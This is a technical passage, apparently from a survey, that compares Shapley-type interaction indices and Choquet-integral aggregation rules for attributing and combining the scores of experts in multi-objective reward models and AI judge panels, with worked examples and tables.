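Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, treat this as a defect. They consider a model with three features, each worth 1 point alone, and a joint effect of c points when all three are present. The Shapley interaction index gives each of the three pairs c/2, so the pair scores sum to 1.5c rather than c. If a model produces 1 point only when all n features are present, its pair scores sum to n/2. With 19 experts as the features, that sum would be 9.5, even though the model's output never exceeds 1.

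The larger share has a reason, however. Gevaert and Saeys define a partnership as a group that changes the output only when all its members are active, so that it behaves like a single player. Suppose three experts produce 6 points together and nothing otherwise. Any two of them form a partnership, and if we merge those two, the merged expert and the third each have a Shapley value of 3. The Shapley interaction index gives the pair the same amount. The three pair scores sum to 9 rather than 6 because each describes a different merger, so each score is meaningful on its own, but they can't be read as shares of one total.

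### Indices whose scores do add up

To get shares, we first choose a maximum order, the size of the largest group that receives its own score. We then require the scores of all groups up to that size to sum to the full output. When the maximum order is 1, only the Shapley value satisfies this efficiency requirement along with linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. At order 2 or higher, many indices satisfy all four, so different researchers add different conditions to single one out.

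Dhamdhere and colleagues' Shapley-Taylor index keeps the effects of large groups out of the scores of small ones. Below the maximum order k, a group's score is simply its Möbius coefficient. At order k, we add the experts in random order, record each group's interaction in the context of the experts that came before all its members, and average over the orders. The formula for a group S of size k is

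ST(S) = (k/n) · Σ Δ(S; T) / C(n − 1, |T|), summed over every coalition T of the other experts,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With k = 1, this is the Shapley value, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes in its taxonomy of attribution methods. The name comes from the Taylor series in calculus, which also describes a function by its derivatives at a starting point and puts everything left over into a final term.

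The extra axiom, called interaction distribution, covers games in which only a complete group T produces anything. In such a game, a smaller group inside T gets no credit if it has fewer than k members. Efficiency and symmetry then require the whole output to be divided equally among the groups of size k inside T. In our example with k = 2, each of the three pairs gets 1 of the trio's 3 points. The pairs therefore get 4 + 1 = 5, 0 + 1 = 1 and −1 + 1 = 0, and the single experts keep the 0, 1 and 2 points they produce alone.

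Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values start from the Shapley values instead. Here n is the maximum order, not the number of experts. Each increase in the order adds the Shapley interactions of larger groups and corrects the smaller groups' scores so that the total stays the same. The correction multiplies the new interactions by Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence whose first terms after 1 are −1/2 and 1/6. Moving to order 2 therefore subtracts half of each pair's score from both experts in the pair. For citations, this gives 3 − (5.5 + 1.5)/2 = −0.5. Moving to order 3 subtracts half of the trio's 3 points from each pair and adds a sixth of them to each expert. The scores then equal the Möbius coefficients, as they always do when the maximum order reaches the number of experts.

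Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, chose their condition by treating attribution as a prediction problem. If a coalition's predicted value is the sum of the scores of all the groups inside it, the best scores are those that minimise

Σ μ(S) · (v(S) − predicted value of S)², summed over every coalition S,

where μ(S) states how much an error on coalition S matters. The Shapley value is itself the solution at order 1 for a particular choice of μ, a fact that predates their work. Tsai and colleagues proved that at any higher order, only one such index satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency. They called it Faith-Shap. Its weights are

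μ(S) ∝ (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ],

except that the predictions for the empty coalition and the full set must be exact.

If we weight all coalitions equally and drop the exactness requirement, we get Faith-Banzhaf. Its scores at the maximum order are the Banzhaf interactions. The underlying problem was solved before the index had this name. Marichal and Mathonet (2007), in *Approximations of Lovász extensions and their induced interaction index*, recount that Hammer and Holzman solved it for orders 1 and 2, and Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens for every order.

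| Index | Efficient? | Depends on a maximum order? | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | No | No | Gives each context size equal weight |
| Banzhaf interaction | No | No | Gives each context equal weight and stays consistent when two experts merge |
| Shapley-Taylor | Yes | Yes | Gives the effects of larger groups only to groups of the maximum size |
| n-Shapley | Yes | Yes | Keeps the Shapley interactions at the maximum order and corrects the smaller groups' scores |
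| Faith-Shap | Yes | Yes | Gives the closest weighted prediction of coalition values, exact for the full set |
| Faith-Banzhaf | No | Yes | Gives the closest prediction when all coalitions count equally |

The scores in our example at a maximum order of 2 are below. Expert 1 is citations, expert 2 is grounding and expert 3 is clarity.

| Index | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
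| Shapley interaction | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 16.5 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 2.75 | 3.25 | 2.25 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 15.75 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| n-Shapley | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 8.25 |

Faith-Banzhaf also has a constant of 0.375, which brings its prediction for the full set to 8.625.

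Faith-Shap gives citations a score of −0.5, even though adding citations never lowers the reward in this model and citations alone produce 0. The score is negative because Faith-Shap has no separate score for the trio. It spreads the trio's 3 points over the pairs, which get 4.5 in total, and subtracts the surplus of 1.5 from the single experts' scores. The −0.5 is therefore only a term in a prediction formula, whereas Shapley-Taylor's score of 0 does estimate what citations do on their own.

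### Why the indices disagree

All the differences among the efficient indices in the last table come from the trio's 3 points. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that n-Shapley, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores are identical, and equal to the Möbius coefficients, when the model has no joint effects above the maximum order. (Researchers who study fuzzy measures call this property k-additivity, where k is the maximum order.) So if two of these indices disagree at order 2, developers can conclude that some group of three or more experts has a joint effect. Agreement doesn't rule out such effects, because the effects of several larger groups can cancel.

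At the maximum order, each index is an average of the same interactions in different contexts, so we can compare the weights directly. Here they are for a pair in a model with five experts:

| Index | No others active | One other | Two others | Three others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction and n-Shapley | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Banzhaf interaction and Faith-Banzhaf | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
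| Faith-Shap | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Shapley-Taylor | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

Shapley-Taylor gives more weight to small contexts, while the other indices weight small and large ones symmetrically. With three experts, a pair has only two contexts, and symmetric weighting gives each 50%, so the Shapley interaction and Faith-Shap give the same score to every pair in our example. Shapley-Taylor gives the smaller context two thirds of the weight, which makes its pair scores half a point lower.

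With four experts, the symmetric rules also differ from each other. If all four together produce 1 point and any smaller group produces nothing, n-Shapley gives each pair 1/3 and each individual expert −1/4, while Faith-Shap gives each pair 3/10 and each individual expert −1/5. Under both rules, the scores sum to 1.

Small contexts aren't a good guide to how a deployed reward model behaves if its experts were trained to operate together. A developer who wants to know how two experts interact in that model may care most about the last column, where every other expert is active. Shapley-Taylor gives that context the least weight. Its emphasis on small contexts is useful instead for describing how the reward builds up as experts are added, starting from none.

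Tsai and colleagues use an invented example to argue that this emphasis can mislead. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1 unit, and each pair loses 0.1 units to poor cooperation. We might expect scores of about 1 for a person and −0.1 for a pair. At order 2, Faith-Shap gives 0.95 and −0.091. Shapley-Taylor gives 0 and +0.1, because nobody produces anything alone, which makes the first two people to arrive seem strongly complementary. The Shapley interaction for each pair is exactly 0.

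If the loss per pair rises to 0.2, the full group of eleven produces nothing. Shapley-Taylor then gives every person and every pair a score of 0, even though any group of two to ten people produces something. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191. The example favours an index designed to predict coalition values, and Shapley-Taylor's 0 for each person is correct for someone working alone. But it shows that when an efficient index gives only zeros, some groups may still produce something.

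With only five experts, a researcher can calculate every index exactly. For larger sets, Tsai and colleagues counted how many times they had to run a model to estimate the pair scores to a fixed accuracy. On film reviews with 15 words, they needed about 890 runs for Faith-Shap, 2,780 for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction. Faith-Shap needed fewer runs partly because they fitted it by a regression that favours scores of zero, whereas they estimated the other two by sampling random orders.

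### A majority vote among three experts

Suppose three experts judge an answer, all three would approve it, and the model accepts it if at least two active experts approve. The value function is then 1 when at least two experts are active and 0 otherwise. No single expert is enough for acceptance, so we might expect an interaction index to show strong interactions between pairs.

When three experts decide by majority vote, the Shapley interaction of every pair is zero. If the third expert is absent, the pair's interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because neither expert forms a majority alone. If the third is present, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either one completes a majority. The two cases have equal weight, so they cancel.

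The same cancellation occurs with more than three experts. Under any rule that accepts an answer when at least q of n experts approve, a pair's interaction is +1 in contexts of q − 2 other experts, −1 in contexts of q − 1 others, and 0 elsewhere. The Shapley index gives both context sizes the same total weight, so the result is zero for every q from 2 to n − 1. For example, a model that needs four approvals out of five would show no pairwise Shapley interaction. Separating the index by context size, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, would reveal both the positive and negative interactions.

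Shapley-Taylor at order 2 gives each pair 1/3 and each single expert 0. Faith-Shap does the opposite, with 1/3 for each expert and 0 for each pair. Both sets of scores sum to 1, and both are correct for their own purpose:

- The Shapley interaction measures whether one expert makes another more or less useful on average. Here it does neither, because the two effects are equally large.
- Shapley-Taylor describes which small groups first produce the output. No expert produces anything alone, so all the credit goes to pairs.
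- Faith-Shap gives the best prediction of each coalition's value from single experts and pairs. Here that prediction is one third of the number of active experts. It gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 where the true values are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and no set of pair scores would improve it under Faith-Shap's weights.

Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the zeros from the Shapley interaction unexpected and call the trio's score of −2 non-intuitive. Each of the three pairs produces 1 point, for a total of 3, but the full set produces only 1, so the trio's Möbius coefficient is −2 to correct the difference. The criticism is stronger for larger groups of voters, where the sum of all the Shapley interactions grows without limit and alternates in sign although the output never exceeds 1. That sum should therefore not be treated as a measure of total interaction.

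None of the three sets of scores is enough to reconstruct the voting rule. That requires order-3 scores, which are 0 for each single expert, 1 for each pair and −2 for the trio under every efficient index in the table. For a reward model with three to five experts, it may be better to publish all the Möbius coefficients alongside any order-2 summary.

### What a negative interaction means

The sign of an interaction index is fairly easy to interpret for a capacity, a value function that never falls when a member joins. *An interaction index for multichoice games* describes a positive index as acting roughly like a minimum, where both criteria must be good, and a negative one as acting like a maximum, where either is enough. Two criteria with a negative index can therefore substitute for each other.

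A negative interaction may reflect redundancy or conflict between experts, because a reward model's value function can fall when an expert joins. Suppose two redundant experts each add 2 points alone and still add only 2 together. Their interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2. Now suppose two other experts each add 1 point alone, but a fusion network treats their signals as contradictory and gives 0 when both are active. Their interaction is also −2, since 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. A developer could probably delete one of the redundant experts safely, but in the second case the model needs repair.

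The sign also depends on the direction of the contributions. If two experts each move the margin by 2 points towards answer B, and together also move it by 2, the value for A over B is −2 for each expert and −2 for the pair. Their interaction is −2 + 2 + 2 = +2, although they are completely redundant. Dhamdhere and colleagues found this pattern in a model of house prices. When the model predicted a below-average price, the single effects were negative and the pair effects positive, which they interpret as substitution between correlated features. A researcher should check which answer each expert favours before interpreting the sign.

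The removal rule can also produce negative interactions. In the earlier case of three gated experts that each have a score contrast of 2, the Shapley interaction of each pair is −1 under rescaling and 0 under zeroing.

*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a redundancy-gap score to separate redundancy from conflict. Its model, FL-I²MoE, classifies inputs that combine text and images or two kinds of image, using separate experts for evidence that is unique to one input type, synergistic or redundant. FL-I²MoE isn't a reward model, and the players in the analysis are words and image patches inside an expert rather than the experts themselves.

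For a pair u and v in a context S, let g(u), g(v) and g(uv) be the gains from adding u, v or both, and let g(max) be the larger of g(u) and g(v). The score uses two quantities:

base = max(0, min(g(uv), g(max))) and span = |g(uv) − g(max)|.

The base is the positive support that the stronger member and the pair share. The span is how far the pair's gain differs from the stronger member's gain. The researchers average both over sampled contexts and calculate

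R = average base / (1 + average span).

A high score should mean that the second feature changes little because the first already provides the evidence. The next table applies the formula to four invented pairs in a single context:

| Case | Gain from first | Gain from second | Gain from both | Interaction | Redundancy gap R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| In conflict | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
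| Additive | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Second adds nothing | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Unlike the interaction index, the score distinguishes the first two cases. But the last row has the same R as the first, even though its second member contributes nothing and couldn't replace the first member. Kim and colleagues describe two features as redundant when either alone nearly suffices, yet their formula uses only the stronger one. Our running example has the same problem. Averaged over both contexts, R is 1.17 for grounding and clarity, which overlap when the pair is alone, and 1.0 for citations and clarity, whose interaction is never negative.

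One remedy is to use both measures and call a pair redundant only if its members help the same answer, its interaction is negative, and its R is high. Another is to replace g(max) in the base with the smaller of the two gains, which would give the last row a score of 0.

The 1 in the denominator also makes the ranking depend on the units of the output. A redundant pair whose members gain 1 point each has R = 1, and so does an additive pair with gains of 3 and 2. Multiplying all outputs by 10 puts the redundant pair far ahead, with an R of 10 against 1.43, while dividing them by 10 puts it behind, with 0.10 against 0.25.

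Kim and colleagues tested both scores on three datasets: film genres, app screens and hate speech. They took the most important 10% of features from each input type, formed pairs across the types, and masked 5% of these pairs, chosen either at random or by score. The score was the Shapley interaction for the synergy expert and R for the redundancy expert. The figures are accuracy in percent, except for film genres, which use micro-F1, a measure for tasks with several correct labels.

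| Dataset | No masking | Synergy expert: random | Synergy expert: by interaction | Redundancy expert: random | Redundancy expert: by R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 67.89 | 57.03 | 56.00 | 61.36 | 59.32 |
| App screens | 54.79 | 51.37 | 47.95 | 52.40 | 51.71 |
| Hate speech | 70.04 | 67.96 | 67.98 | 68.39 | 67.45 |

Masking pairs with a high R lowered performance more than random masking on all three datasets, by 0.7 to 2.0 points. The paper reports the same pattern for the Shapley interaction on all three, but on hate speech the results for targeted and random masking are practically equal. The interaction analysis used one trained model per dataset and four sampled contexts per pair, so differences of about a point are weak evidence.

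The masking test also can't show that the pairs with a high R are redundant. R is high whenever one member has a large gain and the other changes little, so masking such a pair removes at least one strong feature. That would lower accuracy whether or not the other feature could have replaced it. A more direct test would mask each member separately and then both, and check that accuracy drops sharply only when both are masked.

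## What do fuzzy measures and the Choquet integral add?

The indices above all describe a finished model, and computing them requires running it with some of its experts missing. Another approach is to design the combining rule so that its parameters include the interactions. Researchers in multi-criteria decision aid, a field that helps people choose between options judged on several criteria, have developed such rules since the early 1990s. A capacity, also called a fuzzy measure, gives a weight to every coalition of criteria, and the Choquet integral uses those weights to combine the scores.

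### Weights for coalitions

Suppose two experts score answers from 0 to 1. A judge who likes balance rates answers scored (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally, but prefers one scored (0.4, 0.4) to either. Grabisch and Labreuche (2010), in *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals*, use these numbers to show that no weighted sum fits such preferences. Because the unbalanced answers tie, both experts must have the same weight w, so each unbalanced answer gets w and the balanced one gets only 0.8w. Giving the pair its own weight solves the problem. With weights of 0.3 for each expert alone and 1 for the two together, the unbalanced answers get 0.3 and the balanced one gets 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

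A capacity μ assigns a weight to each set of experts. The empty set has weight 0, the full set has weight 1, and adding an expert never lowers the weight. Gustave Choquet introduced capacities in 1953, and Michio Sugeno defined them independently in 1974 as fuzzy measures. The weight μ(S) is the reward for an answer that fully satisfies the experts in S and completely fails the others.

The values in our example with citations, grounding and clarity never fall when an expert joins, so dividing them by 9 gives a capacity. We keep the original 0–9 scale in the steps below for readability.

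### The Choquet integral step by step

Most answers satisfy each expert only partly. The Choquet integral sorts the scores from lowest to highest and builds up the reward in layers:

C(x) = Σ (x₍ᵢ₎ − x₍ᵢ₋₁₎) · μ(Aᵢ), summed over i from 1 to n.

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest score, x₍₀₎ is 0, and Aᵢ contains the expert with score x₍ᵢ₎ and every expert ranked above it. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for citations, 0.3 for grounding and 0.6 for clarity.

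1. All three scores reach 0.3, so the full set contributes 0.3 × 9 = 2.7.
2. Citations and clarity rise by another 0.3, to 0.6, so that pair contributes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.
3. Only citations go on to 0.9. Citations alone are worth 0, so the last layer contributes nothing.

The Choquet integral gives a reward of 3.3 out of 9. A weighted sum with the Shapley values 3, 3.5 and 2.5 as weights would give 5.25. The Choquet integral is lower because citations are worth little without grounding, and this answer is poorly grounded.

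The Möbius coefficients give the same result. *p-Symmetric Fuzzy Measures* (Miranda, Grabisch and Gil, 2008) writes the integral as a sum over all groups T, where each term is the coefficient m(T) times the lowest score in T. The 4 points that citations and grounding produce together therefore count for 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, because the lower of their two scores is 0.3. If the capacity is additive, only single experts have nonzero coefficients, and the integral becomes an ordinary weighted sum.

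Multiplying the scores in each group, instead of taking the lowest, gives another rule, the multilinear extension, which would give this answer 2.89. The two rules agree when every score is 0 or 1 but interpolate differently between those points. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, recall that each rule has its own matching index. If all combinations of scores between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average joint effect of the experts' scores is the Shapley interaction index under the Choquet integral and the Banzhaf interaction index under the multilinear extension.

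### Keeping only the pairs

A capacity for n experts has 2ⁿ − 2 free values, which is 30 for five experts and 524,286 for ArmoRM's 19 objectives. In 1997 Michel Grabisch proposed k-additive capacities, whose Möbius coefficients are zero for every group larger than k and non-zero for at least one group of size k. A k-additive capacity has one free value for each group of 1 to k members, minus one because the full set must have a weight of 1. For k = 2 this is n(n + 1)/2 − 1, or 14 for five experts and 189 for 19 objectives.

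With a 2-additive capacity, the Choquet integral has a simple form:

C(x) = Σ φᵢxᵢ − ½ Σ Iᵢⱼ · |xᵢ − xⱼ|, with the second sum over all pairs.

The φᵢ are the Shapley values of the capacity and add up to 1. Iᵢⱼ is the pair's Shapley interaction, which here equals its Möbius coefficient. A positive interaction lowers the reward when two scores differ, and a negative one raises it. To make sure that a higher score never lowers the reward, every expert must satisfy

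φᵢ − ½ Σ |Iᵢⱼ| ≥ 0, summed over the other experts j.

If two experts have Shapley weights of 0.5 each and score an answer 0.9 and 0.3, the weighted average is 0.6 and the difference between the scores is also 0.6. With an interaction of +0.6, the Choquet integral is 0.6 − ½ × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.42.

| Interaction | Weight of each expert alone | Reward for 0.9 and 0.3 | Reward for 0.6 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
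| +1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| +0.6 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

We can check the second row against the capacity. Each expert alone has a weight of 0.5 − 0.6/2 = 0.2, and the pair has a weight of 1. The first 0.3 of both scores contributes 0.3 × 1, and the remaining 0.6 of the higher score contributes 0.6 × 0.2, for a total of 0.42. The rule returns the lower score when the interaction is +1 and the higher score when it is −1.

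Grabisch and Labreuche also write the 2-additive rule as a weighted average of three kinds of term: single scores, the lower score of each pair with a positive interaction, and the higher score of each pair with a negative one. A weight of 60% on the lower score and 20% on each expert's own score fully describes the rule in the +0.6 row.

Leaving out larger groups also makes the capacity easier to learn. *Fuzzy measures and integrals in MCDA* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2004) reports that fitting a full capacity by least squares was already demanding with eight criteria and nearly infeasible with ten. When the data were comparisons between options, as they usually are for reward models, a huge number of capacities typically fitted equally well. One remedy in the 2010 survey is to choose, from the capacities that fit, the one closest to equal weights. An interaction of zero may then mean only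 that the comparisons contained no evidence about that pair.

Treating some experts as interchangeable also saves parameters. Miranda and colleagues imagine a jury of two mathematicians and two physicists. One mathematician has a weight of 0.3 and one physicist 0.2, but a mathematician and a physicist together have 0.8, because the jury's chair values students who are good at both subjects. The two mathematicians together have only 0.5, less than the sum of their separate weights. Only the number of jurors from each subject matters, so this capacity needs 7 values instead of 14.

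### Interaction in the rule and interaction under removal

The Shapley interaction index can be computed from a capacity or from the results of removing experts. A capacity describes how the rule rewards different answers while every expert is active, whereas a removal experiment measures how the model scores one answer when some experts are removed. In the citations example, v(1) = 0 was originally the value for a model without its grounding and clarity experts. Read as a capacity, it means that a perfectly cited answer with no grounding and no clarity gets a reward of 0.

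The removal method can change the sign of the measured interaction as well as its size. The two-expert rule with an interaction of +0.6 gives 0.42 to an answer that the experts score 0.9 and 0.3. If we remove an expert by setting its score to zero, expert 1 alone gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and expert 2 alone gives 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Their interaction is then 0.42 − 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.18, which is 0.6 times the lower score. If we instead delete every term that involves the removed expert and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, each expert alone returns its own score. The interaction becomes 0.42 − 0.9 − 0.3 = −0.78, so the experts look redundant even though they are complements in the rule.

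A developer should therefore read the capacity to learn what standard the model applies, but test the deletion before removing an expert. The Choquet form can also help in studying deletions. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) fits it to a trained model to estimate Shapley values for the input features.

Interactions can also come from a third source, the correlations in the data. In *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) re-ranked 62 countries by AI capacity. They took the Shapley weights from an existing index and set the interaction between each pair of indicators as close to the negative of their correlation as the monotonicity condition allowed. A negative interaction under this rule means that two indicators rise and fall together. It doesn't reflect a judgment that one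 could replace the other, or a test in which one was removed.

### Scales, signs and prompts

The Choquet integral compares one expert's score with another's, so the same number must mean the same degree of quality for both. Grabisch and Labreuche call such scales commensurate and use the example of a car to show how demanding this requirement is. Few buyers could say whether they prefer a fuel consumption of 5 litres per 100 km to a top speed of 200 km/h. Grabisch and Labreuche solve this by fixing two reference levels on every criterion, 0 for unacceptable and 1 for fully satisfactory.

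Experts trained on comparisons have no such levels, because their scores have no natural zero. Adding a constant to all of one expert's scores doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks answers, but it can reverse the ranking from a Choquet integral. With the +0.6 rule, answer A with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.42, and answer B with 0.5 and 0.5 gets 0.50, so the model ranks B higher. Adding 0.5 to all of expert 2's scores raises A to 0.82 and B to 0.60, so the model now ranks A higher, although the difference between the two answers' scores is unchanged for each expert.

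Combining score contrasts instead, which do have a natural zero, can produce preferences that form a cycle. Suppose three experts score answer A at 3, 2 and 1, answer B at 1, 3 and 2, and answer C at 2, 1 and 3. If the rule takes the median contrast (which is a Choquet integral, as explained below), B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, and no assignment of a single reward to each answer can produce these preferences.

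Developers of reward models already rescale scores for other reasons. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) stretches each criterion's scores within a group of answers to give the criteria similar ranges before combining them, because many criteria use only a narrow part of their range. However, the best answer in a poor group then looks as good as the best in an excellent one. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) measures helpfulness and harmlessness against reference values, so that each reward levels off once it is high enough. Models trained this way had more balanced scores than models trained with a weighted sum. A preference for balance therefore doesn't show that a rule needs interaction terms.

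A second limit is that a capacity can't penalise a high score, while reward criteria often do. In the rubrics that Lv and colleagues use, a high score on a criterion with a negative weight means that the answer has the fault it describes, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) allows rubric weights to be any real number. Reversing the score, so that 1 means the fault is absent, solves this if a high score always counts against the answer, but not for a quality like length, which may help on one prompt and hurt on another. The Choquet formula also accepts value functions that sometimes fall when a criterion is added, but we then lose the simple interpretation in percentages.

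Finally, a single capacity applies the same interactions to every prompt, even though citations may need grounding in a medical answer and hardly matter in a poem. A gate could output the interactions as well as the weights, which for five experts means 14 free numbers per prompt instead of 4. The developer would then have to interpret a separate capacity for every prompt, with much less data to check each one.

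### Bi-capacities for signed scores

If zero has a meaning, such as "neither good nor bad", shifting all the scores until they are positive loses that meaning. One alternative is to combine the good and the bad scores separately and subtract the second result from the first. Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1992 for choices under risk, does this with one capacity for the good scores and another for the bad. But the bad scores then lower the result by the same amount whatever the good scores are. A developer may want a safety failure to lower the reward more when the answer is otherwise detailed and competent.

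Grabisch and Labreuche (2007), in *Bi-capacities Part I*, allow for this with a function of two coalitions. The value v(A, B) is the reward for an answer that is fully good for the experts in A, fully bad for those in B, and neutral for the rest. It never falls when A grows and never rises when B grows. The companion paper, Grabisch and Labreuche (2007), in *Bi-capacities Part II*, extends the Choquet integral by sorting the scores by size and ignoring the sign. For scores of −1, 3 and 2, the result is

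v({2, 3}, {1}) + v({2, 3}, ∅) + v({2}, ∅).

All three scores have a size of at least 1, the second and third have a size of at least 2, and only the second reaches 3, so each layer is one point thick.

In an example from the 2010 survey, a school director marks students in mathematics, statistics and languages, with zero as the neutral mark. Languages matter more than statistics for students who are good at mathematics, and less for students who are bad at it. The director therefore prefers marks of (4, 5, −2) to (4, 6, −3), but (−1, 6, −3) to (−1, 5, −2). A bi-capacity can represent both preferences, but an ordinary capacity with shifted scores cannot, because the first preference requires μ(mathematics, statistics) + μ(statistics) to be below 1 and the second requires the same sum to be above 1.

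Even a bi-capacity can't match the director's policy everywhere. It fails near a mathematics mark of zero, where the two cases meet, because a continuous rule can't suddenly switch the importance of the other subjects. Grabisch and Labreuche proved that this limit applies to every continuous, piecewise linear rule in which higher marks never hurt. Bi-capacities are also large. With n experts they have 3ⁿ values, which is 243 for five experts and more than a billion for 19. They also need a neutral level for each expert, which comparison data doesn't supply.

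### Evidence from image classifiers

*CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, September 2026) is the most recent test of these rules inside a neural network. Its image classifiers are built from named concepts such as "hair", "muzzle" and "tail". An existing model, CLIP, scores how well each concept matches an image, but related concepts overlap so much that "tail" scores highly even on photos that show only a cat's face. One layer of 2-additive Choquet integrals merges the concept scores into eight nodes, and a second layer turns the nodes into class scores.

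Each integral gives non-negative weights to single scores, to the lower score of each pair and to the higher score of each pair, and these weights sum to 1. A concept's Shapley value is its own weight plus half the weights of all the pair terms it belongs to, so computing it requires no sampling. A pair's interaction is the weight on its lower score minus the weight on its higher score, so a large weight on either term is not enough to show an interaction. If the two weights are equal, the terms reduce to an ordinary weighted sum, because the lower and higher scores add up to the sum of the two scores.

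CHOQOLATE was the most accurate method on two of four datasets and second on the other two. On the hardest dataset, with 200 bird species, it reached 34.2%, compared with 35.8% for the best alternative. Its nodes relied on fewer concepts than those of any other method, but the researchers credit the smaller number mainly to the softmax that makes the weights compete, so it is weak evidence for the interaction terms.

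They also removed concepts after training by deleting every first-layer weight that involved them and rescaling the rest. They tested this on two datasets, each with a misleading cue: the background in bird photos (Waterbirds) and gender in face photos (CelebA). The figures are accuracy in percent, overall and for the group of images on which the classifier did worst.

| Method | Waterbirds: overall | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: overall | CelebA: worst group |
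|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 84.6 | 46.5 | 89.2 | 23.9 |
| Concepts excluded before training | 88.4 | 60.3 | 91.8 | 32.2 |
| Concepts removed after training | 89.5 | 68.3 | 92.4 | 37.8 |
| Group-DRO | 82.1 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 47.2 |

Group-DRO is an established method that needs retraining and group labels. Removing the concepts after training clearly helped, but the worst-group figures for this approach vary by 10 to 12 points, so its lead over excluding the concepts from the start may be due to chance.

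CHOQOLATE depends on concept scores that overlap heavily. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the overlap between experts depended heavily on the training objective, so reward models may or may not meet this condition. CHOQOLATE also can't use negative evidence, such as recognising a car by its lack of ears. The number of weights in each integral is the square of the number of inputs, so ArmoRM's 19 objectives would need 361, which is manageable.

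### Panels of AI judges

Searches of the preprint literature up to early December 2026 found no reward model or panel of AI judges that explicitly uses a Choquet integral, though they may have missed work that describes the same rule in other terms. Some panels use one without naming it. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, has three language models grade each essay and takes the median to limit the influence of one unusually harsh or lenient judge. The median of three scores is a Choquet integral whose capacity assigns 0 to any single judge and 1 to any two or more. It extends the previous section's majority vote from yes-or-no verdicts to scores.

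The median also shows what a 2-additive rule can miss. All its pairwise Shapley interactions are zero, so a 2-additive rule with the same Shapley values and interactions would return the mean. When two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67, a score that none of them gave. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, compared the median and the mean on 168,383 sets of three scores. On the two criteria that required the most professional judgment, replacing the median with the mean would have moved more than half of the results by over 0.05.

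Other systems handle disagreement or overlap between judges in other ways. *Judging the Judges* combines two judges' ratings, weighting each according to the judge's confidence. A variant excludes an answer from training when the ratings are too far apart, whereas a positive Choquet interaction would keep the answer and lower its reward. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) adds pairwise terms to a statistical model of the judges' verdicts, so that agreement between judges with a shared weakness counts for less. The paper also proves that a method that treats the judges as independent can remain worse than the best possible method no matter how many judges are added. The pairwise terms describe how the judges' errors occur together, so they are closer to Campello and colleagues' correlations than to a preference for balanced answers.

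The nearest explicit use with language models is *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* (2025), which combines several kinds of evidence with a Choquet integral to decide whether one event caused another. The nearest learning method is in *A Multinomial Probit Model with Choquet Integral and Attribute Cut-offs* (2021), which doesn't involve language models and uses the integral as the hidden utility behind people's choices between options. A reward model could do the same by putting the integral's output into the Bradley-Terry formula, provided its experts' scores were comparable.

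## When do experts produce a judgment only together?

A capacity explicitly lists every joint effect in a reward rule. Giving each expert a single credit hides these effects, and very different reward models can have the same credits.

### Two models with the same Shapley values

In the example with citations, grounding and clarity, the experts' Shapley values are 3, 3.5 and 2.5. A second model whose experts add 3, 3.5 and 2.5 points, whichever others are active, would have the same Shapley values.

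| Active experts | Running example | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (citations) | 0 | 3 |
| 2 (grounding) | 1 | 3.5 |
| 3 (clarity) | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 9 | 9 |

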